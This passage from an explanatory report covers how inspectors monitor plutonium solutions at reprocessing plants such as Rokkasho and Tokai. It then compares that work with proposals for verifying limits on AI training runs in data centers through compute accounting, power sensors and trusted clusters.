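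Another method in the report looked for a pattern of unusual readings across several sensors. Each sensor gave only a "low", "medium" or "high" reading, and the program estimated how often the whole pattern had occurred, allowing for unreliable or missing readings. Over 80 simulated batches, the error in its estimate of the missing plutonium grew more slowly than the error in the balance. The method was very likely to detect a loss that accountancy would seldom detect.

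Burr and colleagues explain that it performed well mainly because its designers had built it to detect that particular pattern. It also treated the different parts of the system as independent, which they acknowledge is wrong for solution monitoring and accountancy. A material balance is less sensitive to any one kind of loss, but inspectors do not have to guess the kind in advance.

The report also describes a laboratory experiment with a real removal. Researchers removed some neodymium, a metal that stood in for the nuclear material, from a small extraction system over about 47 minutes. Optical sensors and flow meters indicated a loss of 3.0 millimoles, close to the known amount of 2.9. But the test lasted only a few hours in a simple system, and the sensors measured the metal's concentration directly, which tank gauges cannot do.

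### False alarms from hundreds of checks

The examples above use only two tests. If the software checks each of Rokkasho's roughly 92 monitored vessels ten times a day, it makes about 920 checks a day. If each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, inspectors can expect about 0.92 false alarms a day, or 336 a year. Even if each takes an hour to resolve, that is about two months of an inspector's working time.

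Raising the alarm limits would reduce the number of false alarms. For the whole plant to have about one a year, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about three in a million. If the errors follow a bell curve, this means raising the limit from 3.1 to 4.5 standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 0.8 liters from the earlier transfer example, the smallest loss that a check would detect with 95% probability rises from 3.8 to 4.9 liters. This is a fairly small reduction in sensitivity for eliminating more than 300 false alarms.

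Real errors do not always follow a bell curve, and a record of 100 past transfers gives almost no information about events that should happen three times in a million. Suzuki and Demuth think setting the false-alarm rate requires real tank data, either from the plant itself before it opens or from a similar plant.

The 2012 report describes losses that were hard to detect by accountancy alone but fairly easy to detect with process monitoring as well. It adds that a full system accounting for the large number of tests had not yet been developed, so the false-alarm rate was still under evaluation. Without that rate, the improved detection in the report's more complex examples is hard to judge, since any system can detect more losses by raising more alarms.

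In the 2015 paper, Burr and colleagues propose that software evaluate the results every day or every ten days but decide only once a year whether to raise an alarm. Inspectors could then choose one false-alarm rate for the whole year. The yearly decision would coincide with the partial shutdown and cleanout that many plants schedule, when most of the material is easier to measure.

The paper demonstrates the idea with daily results from 13 simulated vessels and a daily balance. The simulated plant uses molten salt instead of acid, and its measurement errors, 1% random and 0.5% constant, are only illustrative. Waiting up to a year for a decision is also hard to reconcile with a goal of detecting a loss of separated plutonium within a month. Inspectors would probably need a second, faster test for abrupt losses, and its false alarms would have to count toward the same yearly limit.

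### The Barnwell records

A plant with known losses would be a much better test than a simulation. The Barnwell Nuclear Fuels Plant in South Carolina served as a test site for safeguards in the early 1980s. A computerized system collected process data, and experimenters removed known volumes of liquid at known places and times. The researchers behind the 2012 report knew of no other such records that were free of commercial restrictions.

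By then, the electronic data were no longer recoverable and only printed graphs remained. They covered five test runs of about a week each. The researchers chose one run and tried to turn its graphs back into numbers. Each graph had two lines, which often crossed, and one was usually dashed. Software could not follow them reliably, so someone had to mark the points by hand.

The reconstructed data did not make sense. The researchers had trouble identifying when the known removals occurred in the data. The same batch appeared to leave one tank and enter the next at different times and in different amounts, and the extraction columns did not seem to have settled into steady operation. Michael Ehinger, who had taken part in the original tests, examined the results and could not explain the inconsistencies either. Graphs from the other four runs looked no more promising.

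Burr and colleagues concluded that the data were less useful than they had hoped. The faults may have been in the original records, the reconstruction or both. The records still showed how readings behave in some tanks between transfers, but not how reliably a monitoring system would detect a loss.

The project had other real data, including two years of hourly readings from nine uranium tanks at the Savannah River Site, also in South Carolina, and nearly a year of readings taken every five minutes from nine tanks at Tokai. These can help researchers estimate normal variation and false-alarm rates. But to estimate the chance of detection, researchers have to add an artificial loss to the data or simulate the whole plant, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

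### Risk models and the Sandia plant

Suzuki and Demuth tried to account for the behavior of a possible diverter as well as measurement errors. They use a Markov model, in which a plant has a given probability of moving between states such as normal operation, attempted diversion and detection. The model counts each significant quantity that the plant processes as an opportunity for diversion. Each safeguards measure has its own frequency and chance of detecting something wrong.

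They also simulated an abrupt loss of about 8 kg in a future plant for fuel from fast breeder reactors. More than 80 kg of plutonium would pass through this plant each day, so the loss would be hard to see in the balance. They report that a program monitoring the tanks could recognize the loss, but they don't give a detection probability with a matching false-alarm rate.

Suzuki and Terao (2013) extend this approach in *Solution Monitoring Evaluated by Proliferation Risk Assessment and Fuzzy Optimization Analysis*. They use a Markov model, game theory to study deterrence, and fuzzy optimization, which allows a design to meet goals such as low cost to varying degrees. They conclude that solution monitoring is effective as part of a cost-effective design, but that the possibility of the operator falsifying data creates inherent difficulties. They present the calculations as feasibility studies.

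A diverter might be deterred long before the chance of detection reaches 95%. In the simplest game model of deterrence, if a diverter would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, it should give up once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. A game model can show how deterrence depends on what a government would gain from plutonium and lose from exposure, but nobody can measure those values.

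Sandia National Laboratories has a detailed simulation of a reprocessing plant, called the Separations and Safeguards Performance Model. *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2011) describes how the model tracks 99 chemical elements through the process and simulates more than a hundred measurements. Users can set the random and constant errors of each instrument, introduce a loss and see whether Page's test or another statistical test raises an alarm. The paper reports that more precise measurements make little difference in areas that handle only small quantities of plutonium.

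Cipiti and colleagues write that their approach could greatly improve the detection of both abrupt and protracted losses, but they are describing a future plant that combines accountancy, process monitoring, staff procedures and physical security. Many of the plutonium measurements they simulate do not exist in today's plants. The 2011 version of the simulation also assigns each element a fixed split in the extraction equipment, so it does not reproduce some changes in operation correctly. Its results are useful for comparing designs but do not show how much solution monitoring alone would add at Rokkasho.

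In later work with the same model, Cipiti and Shoman argue that a balance of the total mass of solution can often detect a direct loss quickly, and they name Rokkasho's system as an existing example. They also propose a machine-learning program, not yet developed in detail, that would learn only from normal operation because real plants cannot provide examples of diversion. The program would draw a boundary around the normal data and raise an alarm after several results in a row fell outside it. Its designers would not have to specify every possible loss in advance, but a later change in how the operator runs the plant could also fall outside the boundary.

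### What is an assurance without a number worth?

The people who developed solution monitoring value it for more than its effect on detection probabilities. Burr and colleagues write that it also helps inspectors find and resolve anomalies, maintain continuity of knowledge and improve estimates of measurement error. *Solution Monitoring* (Burr, Coulter and colleagues, 2003) also discusses both qualitative and quantitative benefits. If a monthly MUF is 10 kg, inspectors have one number from the balance for the whole area, and the tank records help them find where and when the discrepancy arose. The 2012 report adds that safeguards work in layers, so even a small contribution can be significant.

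Skeptics reply that the IAEA set numerical goals for a reason. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's own advisory group identified four terms in its safeguards objective that needed numbers, including the risk of detection and the probability of a false alarm. If inspectors say only that monitoring makes them more confident that a plant is running as declared, other governments cannot tell whether inspectors would have a 25% or a 90% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg.

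Lyman wants stricter numerical standards, even if this means more false alarms. In the 2012 report's example, with the balance alone, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the chance of detecting the loss from 26% to 56%. That is a bigger gain than the flow meter with a 1% error provided. But monthly balances would then produce between two and three false alarms a year, and the discrepancy at the Japanese fuel plant took years to resolve.

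The published results support the practitioners' view that monitoring can help, particularly with precise instruments and a good record of normal operation, but they don't show how much it improves the chance of detecting a loss, which is the number the skeptics want. The 2012 report lists the choice between qualitative and quantitative assessment as unresolved, and the 2015 paper says that nobody was yet trying to use process monitoring quantitatively to meet the detection goals. Practitioners can fairly say that an unmeasured benefit may still be real, but this doesn't justify treating it as large.

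Monitoring data help only if someone uses them well, as the leak at Thorp illustrates. Lyman reports that European inspectors apparently had independent access to the plant's process data and ran their own statistical tests, but he found no indication that they noticed the leak before the operator did. The inspectors probably did not make the right comparison or did not act on it, since imprecise gauges are unlikely to have hidden such a large loss. None of the detection probabilities above account for either failure.

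## What can tank readings not show?

Pressure readings give inspectors the volume, density and mass of the liquid in a tank, but not what is dissolved in it. A uranium solution and a plutonium solution with the same depth and density produce the same pressures in the dip tubes. Johnson and Ehinger call the tank measurements at Rokkasho "invaluable" for following solution in real time, but add that the system does not provide the concentrations that inspectors need.

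### Why density is not enough

Plutonium makes a solution denser, but so do uranium and nitric acid, while heat makes it less dense. Roughly,

density = base + a × uranium + b × plutonium + c × acid − d × temperature

The calculation of a solution's density starts from the density of water at a reference temperature, then adjusts for the solution's temperature and three concentrations. A thermometer measures the temperature, but the three concentrations are unknown, and a single density reading can't determine all of them.

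Suppose, for illustration, that each gram of uranium or plutonium per liter adds 0.0014 g per cubic centimeter to the density, and each mole of acid per liter adds 0.03. The dissolved fuel that leaked at Thorp contained 2.3 g of plutonium per liter, which would add about 0.003 g per cubic centimeter. An error of 0.1 moles per liter in the assumed acidity would change the calculated density by about the same amount, so density is almost useless for measuring the plutonium in such a solution.

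Density is a more reliable measure of plutonium concentration after purification, when plutonium is the main metal in the liquid. At Tokai's 180 g per liter, the plutonium would add about 0.25 g per milliliter to the density. The same error in the acidity would change the calculated plutonium concentration by only about 1.2%, but in a 300-liter tank that is more than 600 g of plutonium.

The tanks of highly radioactive liquid waste at Tokai are an extreme case, because they contain little plutonium and much other material. *Final Report on Feasibility Study of Pu Monitoring and Solution Measurement* (Sekine, Matsuki and colleagues, 2020) gives laboratory results from 2017 for three of these tanks. The last column shows each concentration multiplied by the volume in the tank.

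| Tank | Density (g/cm³) | Acid (mol/L) | Uranium (g/L) | Plutonium (g/L) | Plutonium in tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V33 | 1.252 | 1.73 | 2.74 | 0.110 | 8 kg |
| V34 | 1.191 | 2.24 | 5.18 | 0.250 | 20 kg |
| V35 | 1.249 | 2.34 | 6.65 | 0.356 | 27 kg |

V33 and V35 differ in density by only 0.24%, but V35 contains more than three times as much plutonium. V33 is slightly denser even though it has less acid, uranium and plutonium, presumably because it contains more of other dissolved substances.

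### How samples and monitoring support each other

Inspectors therefore need laboratory samples. If a tank holds 300 liters of solution and a sample contains 180 g of plutonium per liter, the tank holds 54 kg of plutonium. If the solution's mass and density then stay constant for three weeks, apart from the usual evaporation, inspectors have good reason to believe that the 54 kg is still there, and they may not need another sample. When the operator sends the batch to another tank, inspectors can apply the same concentration to the volume that arrives, after allowing for any liquid already in that tank.

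IAEA design guidance distinguishes measurement, which gives a quantity and its uncertainty, from monitoring, which gives a qualitative result that may have no stated uncertainty. In this example, the sample and the volume together are a measurement, and the three weeks of steady readings are monitoring that extends the measurement's useful life.

The sampling system at Rokkasho can serve only a few vessels at once, so monitoring lets inspectors account for liquid that moves while they wait for samples from other tanks. Inspectors learned at Tokai to agree with the operator on rules for taking an inventory, so that as much plutonium as possible is in calibrated tanks at that moment. At Rokkasho too, the parties schedule the inventory for a time when most of the material is in vessels that inspectors can verify.

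The sample limits the accuracy of the plutonium figure. The IAEA guidance gives a typical uncertainty of 1 to 2% once sampling and uneven mixing are included, or 550 to 1,100 g for a 55 kg batch. The 0.05% volume uncertainty of Rokkasho's best gauges corresponds to only 28 g. Better gauges would therefore barely improve the plutonium figure, although they would still help inspectors notice missing liquid.

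The sample analyzed also has to represent the whole tank, and a pressure gauge cannot show whether it does. Sekine and colleagues sampled V35 in February 2017 and again in December, and the plutonium concentration in the second set was 8% lower. They warn that much of the plutonium in these tanks is in sludge, which may be unevenly distributed. At the Karlsruhe plant, the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the laboratory was not measuring the undissolved fuel particles.

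Samples can also show whether the plant's chemistry is running as declared. At Rokkasho, inspectors compare the flow of neptunium, another metal in spent fuel, with the flow the operator declared for each stage, including the waste. Johnson and Ehinger suggest extending the method to other elements. An unexpected amount of neptunium in one stream could indicate a change in the separation process even when every tank level looks normal.

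### Columns and evaporators

The dip-tube method relies on the liquid being settled and uniform in density. In Rokkasho's extraction columns, pulses mix two liquids, a watery solution and an oily solvent, by pushing them up and down. Plutonium passes from one liquid to the other, and its concentration changes with height. The pressure at the bottom depends on the combined weight of both liquids, so it can't show how much plutonium is in either.

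To calculate the contents, one could divide the column into short sections and add them up:

plutonium in column = sum over sections of (water volume × its concentration + solvent volume × its concentration)

Nobody can sample every section of a running column, so the operator has to estimate the quantities inside it from process conditions. The plutonium evaporator is similarly hard to measure because dilute solution flows in while vapor and concentrated solution flow out, and the boiling liquid has no steady surface.

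The operator's scale models of a column and the evaporator help test its formulas. Staff can stop a model, measure what is inside and compare the result with the formula's estimate, which they can't readily do in a radioactive cell during production. The comparison is only a guide to the full-size equipment, and only for conditions similar to those in the tests. Ehinger and Johnson report that experience at Tokai had already shown that different operating conditions need separate estimates.

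An error in such a formula can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a formula gives results that are 10% too low. If a column contains 20 kg of plutonium at both the start and end of a balance period, the books show 18 kg both times and the error cancels. If the column instead contains 30 kg at the end, the books show 27 kg. The recorded increase is then 9 kg instead of 10 kg, so 1 kg of plutonium appears to be missing. A change in operating conditions can therefore create a discrepancy even when the formula and the instruments stay the same.

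Specialists use the term "unmeasurable inventory" for the contents of the columns and evaporators and the plutonium in pipes, pumps and similar equipment. The operator can estimate some of it from the equipment's design and the flow rate, or from measurements in connected vessels. Johnson and Ehinger found the liquid in pipes harder to estimate than the contents of the columns and evaporator, and they recommend that future plants be compact, with no more piping than necessary.

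### Plutonium outside the tanks

Plutonium also leaves the monitored liquid. Fine particles of tubing and undissolved fuel can pass into the process or stay behind on filters. Ehinger and Johnson think these particles contain very little plutonium but call the amount "virtually impossible to quantify". Some plutonium also ends up in the hulls, in liquid waste that the plant turns into glass, and in contaminated equipment and rubbish. The purified product becomes a powder of mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, which has no liquid level to monitor.

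Neutron counters, gamma-ray detectors, precision scales and cameras monitor these materials. The powder area alone has 142 neutron detectors on its glove boxes (sealed work enclosures), used to estimate how much plutonium is inside. *Results of Active Test of Uranium-Plutonium Co-denitration Facility at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* reports that the measuring instruments there performed as expected in tests with plutonium from spent fuel.

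Several of the waste instruments measure plutonium indirectly. They count neutrons from curium, a much stronger neutron source, and calculate the amount of plutonium using the plutonium-to-curium ratio measured in laboratory samples. This calculation assumes that fuel left in the hulls has the same ratio as the fuel that dissolved, an assumption specialists were still debating in 2009.

### Looking for plutonium through the wall

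A detector that measured plutonium in the tanks continuously would fill the largest gap in solution monitoring. According to *Feasibility Study Result of Advanced Solution Measurement and Monitoring Technology* (2018), the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and Rokkasho's operator first developed a neutron detector for purified solution, which is easier to measure because it contains little other radioactive material. In 2015, the Japanese agency and American laboratories began a three-year study of whether a similar measurement was possible in solution full of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms.

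Nakamura, Tomikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Feasibility Study of Advanced Measurement Technology for Solution Monitoring at Reprocessing Plant*, took radiation measurements around the waste tanks at Tokai, which stand in thick concrete cells. The dose rate beside one tank was about 20 sieverts an hour, at which a person could receive a fatal dose in about 15 minutes. After practicing on a mock-up, the team used a long plastic rod to push small detectors through inspection pipes into the cell. They measured the gamma dose and counted neutrons at different positions, and compared the results with a computer model of the tank.

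The neutron measurements were stable. Near the most active position beside V35, repeated ten-minute counts varied by only about 0.5%, and movement of the liquid's surface made no noticeable difference. But about 99.9% of the neutrons came from curium, so halving the plutonium and leaving the curium unchanged would reduce the neutron output by about 0.05%, a tenth of the variation between ten-minute counts. When Sekine and colleagues varied only the plutonium in their simulations, the neutron rate also barely changed.

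When the researchers reduced the curium and plutonium together, the neutron rate fell in proportion. Inspectors can therefore use the detector to estimate plutonium if they already know its ratio to curium, but that ratio varies between tanks. The count rate beside V33 was about 45% of the rate beside V35. Applying the same percentage to V35's plutonium concentration of 0.356 g per liter gives about 0.16 g per liter for V33, nearly 50% more than the 0.11 g per liter the laboratory found. The researchers expected tanks with different ratios to need different calibration curves.

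The team concluded that combining neutron and gamma measurements could possibly monitor changes in the amount of plutonium. This seems a little generous, because the experiments showed that detectors can work in a very hostile place and follow curium, but not that they can detect a change in plutonium alone. The gamma measurements did not show this either, and the team listed using gamma spectra as a future challenge.

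Sekine and colleagues wanted the next test to be in an input accountability tank or the extraction process, where the plutonium concentration is higher, and to include a full uncertainty estimate. Tokai's main plant is no longer a good place for this test because staff finished flushing out its remaining nuclear material in February 2024.

### Reading the gamma spectrum

Another approach is to look for changes in the whole gamma-ray spectrum, which is the number of gamma rays a detector records at each energy. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the spectrum depends on the mixture of isotopes in the liquid.

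Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built the Multi-Isotope Process Monitor on this principle. *Advanced Process Monitoring Techniques for Safeguarding Reprocessing Facilities* (Orton, Bryan and colleagues, 2010) explains that the monitor compares spectra statistically to recognize abnormal conditions in a process stream. The researchers were also developing an optical monitor that measures concentrations of uranium, plutonium and neptunium from how the solution absorbs and scatters light. This would address the ambiguity of density much more directly, but light has to pass through the solution, so the monitor needs more equipment in the radioactive cell than a steel tube.

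In fiscal year 2015, the team took the gamma monitor to H-Canyon, a reprocessing plant at the Savannah River Site, to collect data for developing its software. *Preprocessing Analysis of the Multi Isotope Process Monitor* examines one practical problem, how to line up the spectra before comparing them. If a detector's energy scale drifts, the same gamma ray appears at a slightly different energy, and the software could wrongly flag this as a change in the liquid.

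Coble and Meier (2019), in *Monitoring Aqueous Reprocessing Systems for Detection of Facility Misuse*, analyzed the H-Canyon spectra in two steps. Principal component analysis first reduces each spectrum, which has counts at many energies, to a few numbers that capture most of the variation. A sequential probability ratio test then keeps a running score:

S(new) = S(old) + log(probability of the reading if something changed / probability if all is normal)

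A reading raises the score if it fits a change better than it fits normal operation, and lowers it if the reverse is true. The test signals a change if the score rises above an upper limit, and the result is normal operation if the score falls below a lower one. Like Page's test, this test can add up weak evidence from many readings.

The analysis detected small, protracted losses in a hypothetical scenario. This is encouraging because the spectra came from a real plant, with its ordinary noise and variation, but the result depends on how well the scenario represents the change that a real loss would cause in the spectrum. Coble and Meier present an alarm as a reason for further inspection, which is sensible because a change in the spectrum is not a measurement of missing plutonium.

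With this method, an inspector can learn that a solution's spectrum looks abnormal without seeing the solution's exact composition. That may make the monitor more acceptable to an operator with commercial secrets, but it leaves the inspector with less information for finding the cause.

Researchers in Japan have tried placing gamma detectors beside pipes, where solution monitoring has no gauges. *Gamma-ray Pipe Monitoring for Comprehensive Safeguards Process Monitoring of Reprocessing Facilities* (Mukai, Seya and colleagues, 2017) proposes adding these detectors to the tank measurements. In a test at the Tokai facility that turns plutonium solution into powder, a detector recorded gamma rays while solution moved between tanks. From the data, researchers could later determine the mix of isotopes, the flow rate, the volume and the timing of the batch. That solution was already purified, so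 the test avoided the strong gamma radiation from fission products that made the waste tanks so difficult to measure.

Researchers in the United States are still working on continuous measurement. In September 2025, Lines presented *On-line monitoring coupled with AI*, a set of slides on controlling nuclear processes and accounting for the material while they run. She argues that AI can help interpret large and complex data from nuclear processing but needs information from "robust and diverse monitoring tools". She cites a 2025 experiment in which a spectrometer followed material through a simulated separation process. A Los Alamos magazine, LANL (2025), describes a project to track plutonium in real time with neutron sensors throughout the laboratory's plutonium facility. That facility makes weapon components and is not a reprocessing plant, but high background radiation has been a problem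 there too.

### People who know the plant

New detectors would add to the hundreds of signals that inspectors at Rokkasho already receive. Software can sort the signals and limit false alarms, but somebody still has to know what the plant was doing at the time. If the measured density in a waiting tank rises, the cause might be evaporation, a change in acidity or a dirty dip tube. An inspector who knows the process can judge which of these is plausible and which sample or operating record would confirm the cause.

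Experience at Tokai suggests that better software reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. Inspectors there at first had only simple graphs. The software for near-real-time accountancy, introduced there in 1991, was not "inspector friendly", and its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. Ehinger and Johnson report that reviewing camera pictures at Rokkasho also takes a great deal of inspectors' time, even with improved software.

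The Karlsruhe plant was small enough for inspectors to get to know it and recognize which activities were routine. Rokkasho is much larger, and the IAEA's staff changes continually, so knowledge is lost when experienced people leave. Their successors are hard to train while the plant is idle. It last processed spent fuel in 2008, and many of the inspectors who work there when it opens will never have seen it run.

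## What would inspectors measure in an AI data center instead of tanks and liquid?

An AI data center houses thousands of accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Companies use them mainly for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, can do about 10¹⁵ a second.

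Under an agreement that limits large training runs, inspectors would have to confirm that an operator did the work it declared and did not also carry out an undeclared training run above the limit.

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty with inspectors exists. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a non-binding call for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published the same month, argues that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments. Researchers have been working on ways to do this for several years.

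### What the proposals would have inspectors check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design. Software built into each accelerator chip would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in its memory. The operator would keep a record of every training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take the saved copies from a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that each copy came from a declared run. Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

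Shavit compared the problem to the early nuclear age, when the same centrifuges could enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. He acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many of which lacked the security features his design needs.

Later proposals pay more attention to equipment outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Two use external devices: network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. The other four rely on security features in the chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

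*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The threshold is 16 because a cluster of that size could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

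Article VII of the draft provides for continuous on-site checks. Inspectors could use cameras, devices on the chips, the operator's declarations, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work. If these checks do not give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

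Inspectors might not need to monitor every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first setting aside chips that could not contribute to a large training run, then showing that the rest are not being used for one. But developers are getting better at training one model across many small clusters, which makes it harder to set any chips aside safely.

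### A balance of chip-hours

Baker and colleagues propose a counterpart of the material balance, called compute accounting. One version counts chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour:

unexplained remainder = installed chip-hours − declared training − declared inference − idle time

Here is an invented balance for a data center with 10,000 accelerators over 30 days.

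| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Installed (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Declared training | 2,500,000 |
| Declared inference | 3,600,000 |
| Idle time | 900,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 200,000 |

Accelerators rarely reach their peak speed. If these chips average 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second while working, 200,000 chip-hours is enough for about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the draft treaty's ban but 29 times the level at which a training run would need approval.

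If all 10,000 chips worked at that rate for the whole month, they would do about 10²⁵ FLOP:

10,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

A 10% error in the balance could therefore hide a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. To detect such a run with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would need the balance to have a standard deviation of no more than about 3% of the month's total. A monthly plutonium balance at Rokkasho would need a standard deviation of about 0.5%, so a data center of this size looks easier to monitor. But with 100,000 accelerators, the maximum standard deviation falls to 0.3%. For a given percentage error, the absolute error grows with the size of the site while the limit stays the same, which is the problem Miller identified at large reprocessing plants.

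An operator could break the limit quickly or slowly, as with abrupt and protracted diversion. The whole site could do 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, and about 80 of its chips, less than 1% of them, could do that in a year. The slow version would again be harder to detect.

Part of this balance is much easier than the one for plutonium. Accelerators are separate items with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them as they count fuel assemblies. There are no opening and closing inventories, because an unused chip-hour cannot be saved for next month. No residue builds up inside the equipment either. But the balance covers only declared sites. Finding secret ones is a separate task that relies on chip tracking and intelligence agencies.

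The hard part is working out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues report that utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming.

Suppose the operator declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilization, the run takes about 2.1 million chip-hours, and at 50% it takes about 1.7 million. If inspectors assume 40% but the operator secretly achieves 50%, it has about 420,000 chip-hours to spare, enough for 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP of hidden work. If inspectors assume 50% to be safe, an honest operator that achieves only 40% can't explain the same 420,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues prefer the stricter assumption, and suggest that inspectors could help honest operators reach it. They acknowledge that giving a rival technical assistance has a political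 drawback.

Inspectors could instead estimate how many operations a chip performs by multiplying the energy it uses by the number of operations it does per joule. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that operations per joule depend on the numerical format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and its voltage. The operator controls all of these, and can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. They conclude that power measurements alone constrain computation only weakly.

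During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them, so they do more operations than the model strictly requires. An operator could overstate the amount of recalculation and use the claimed operations for something else, so inspectors would have to cap how much recalculation they accept.

Baker and colleagues also consider having inspectors count only the chip-hours whose power pattern fits the declared work, since different kinds of work draw power in different rhythms. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one accelerator, with a probe clamped to its power supply. He recorded the permitted work first and had software flag anything unlike it, so the software needed no examples of forbidden training. But if the operator trains a model while inspectors record the "permitted" work, later training will look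 normal. The baseline for tank transfers at Rokkasho has the same weakness.

### Which readings, and whose sensors

The most convenient readings come from the accelerators. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine signals that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, utilization and memory use. Collecting these signals once a second does not noticeably slow the chip, and they contain none of the operator's code, data or model parameters.

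This works well for a cloud company checking what a customer does with rented chips, because the customer doesn't control the hardware. But an operator inspected under a treaty would control its own hardware, so Rahman and Tajdari assume added hardware protection that stops the operator from altering the readings or feeding in false ones. Kimpson and colleagues write that the necessary tamper-resistant equipment does not exist yet. Rokkasho's inspectors face a similar problem with the signals they split from the operator's gauges, and adding authentication late was expensive.

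Sensors outside the chip avoid this dependence, but they differ a great deal in what they show.

| Signal | What it shows | Likely owner of the sensor | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | How much electricity the site uses in total | Inspectors | The scale and timing of the operator's work |
| Rack or server power | Which machines are active, and for how long | Inspectors | How the operator divides its capacity |
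| Current into a single chip | The detailed rhythm of the work | Inspectors | Possibly the design of the model |
| Chip-reported power | The chip's own reading of its power draw | Operator | The type and timing of the work |
| Chip-reported utilization | How much of the time the chip is busy | Operator | The type and timing of the work |
| Memory activity | How full and how busy the memory is | Operator | The rough size of the model |
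| Network traffic | What the chips send one another | Inspectors, or both sides jointly | Models, data and code, if inspectors can read it |

A chip can report that it is busy 100% of the time while doing only 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of, so inspectors can't use its reported utilization directly in the FLOP calculation.

Facility power is the easiest to measure, and a few ordinary electricity meters may be enough. But electricity has many other uses, as Baker and colleagues point out, so the total does not show that a facility is doing AI work. The pattern of power use over time may be more informative, because training repeats nearly the same step many times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham look for this repetition in the modeled power draw of a whole data center.

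Measuring individual chips gives smaller errors than measuring whole racks, but it needs far more equipment. Baker and colleagues estimate that one sensor for every data center accelerator would mean making and installing millions of sensors. One per rack would be much cheaper, but the parties would have to accept larger errors.

Network traffic could reveal the most. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so even the volume of traffic helps distinguish the two. But this traffic stays inside the building, so a tap on the data center's internet connection would miss it. Tapping every link between chips would mean redesigning hardware that manufacturers keep secret. If the traffic were encrypted, inspectors also couldn't check its content without the operator's key.

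*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic, but if it works, it could settle the question of who owns the sensor, because neither side would own it alone.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

Operators have good reason to worry about these sensors. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic field or memory traffic. A rival government could also hide a spying or sabotage device inside a power meter.

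Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published sensor designs. The operator could take apart a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions. Tamper-evident cases would help inspectors detect tampering, and inspectors would also open a random sample of the cases. The sensors would have no internet connection, and inspectors could read the logs on site while the operator watched.

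The inspectors still need to compare the readings with the operator's code and data, which the operator most wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the inspectors supply and secure. The operator would control the room around it, supervise its use and limit what information leaves. The cluster could rerun parts of the declared work and output only a "yes" or "no" on compliance.

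A one-word answer reveals very little, while a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm, though a full model might take terabytes. But an inspector who is told only "no" has nothing to investigate. Baker and colleagues would let the answers become more detailed as suspicion grows, starting with a request for clarification and moving to a closer investigation of one site or activity. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off its chips. This seems more workable than fixing one level of secrecy in advance, but the parties would have to agree beforehand on what justifies each step. Otherwise an operator could refuse just when inspectors need more detail.

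### Where the comparison with plutonium holds and where it breaks

A reprocessing plant and an AI data center are both large industrial sites where a physical process runs day and night and leaves traces that instruments can record. In both, the operator declares its work and inspectors look for departures from the declaration. Kimpson compares his alarm to an anomaly under IAEA safeguards. It gives inspectors a reason to investigate, but the cause may be an innocent change of plan.

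The biggest difference is that plutonium is conserved. If a balance at Rokkasho does not close, inspectors can ask the operator to stop, clean out the equipment and measure again. Inspectors at a data center could not go back and measure last month's computation, because the chips look the same whatever they ran.

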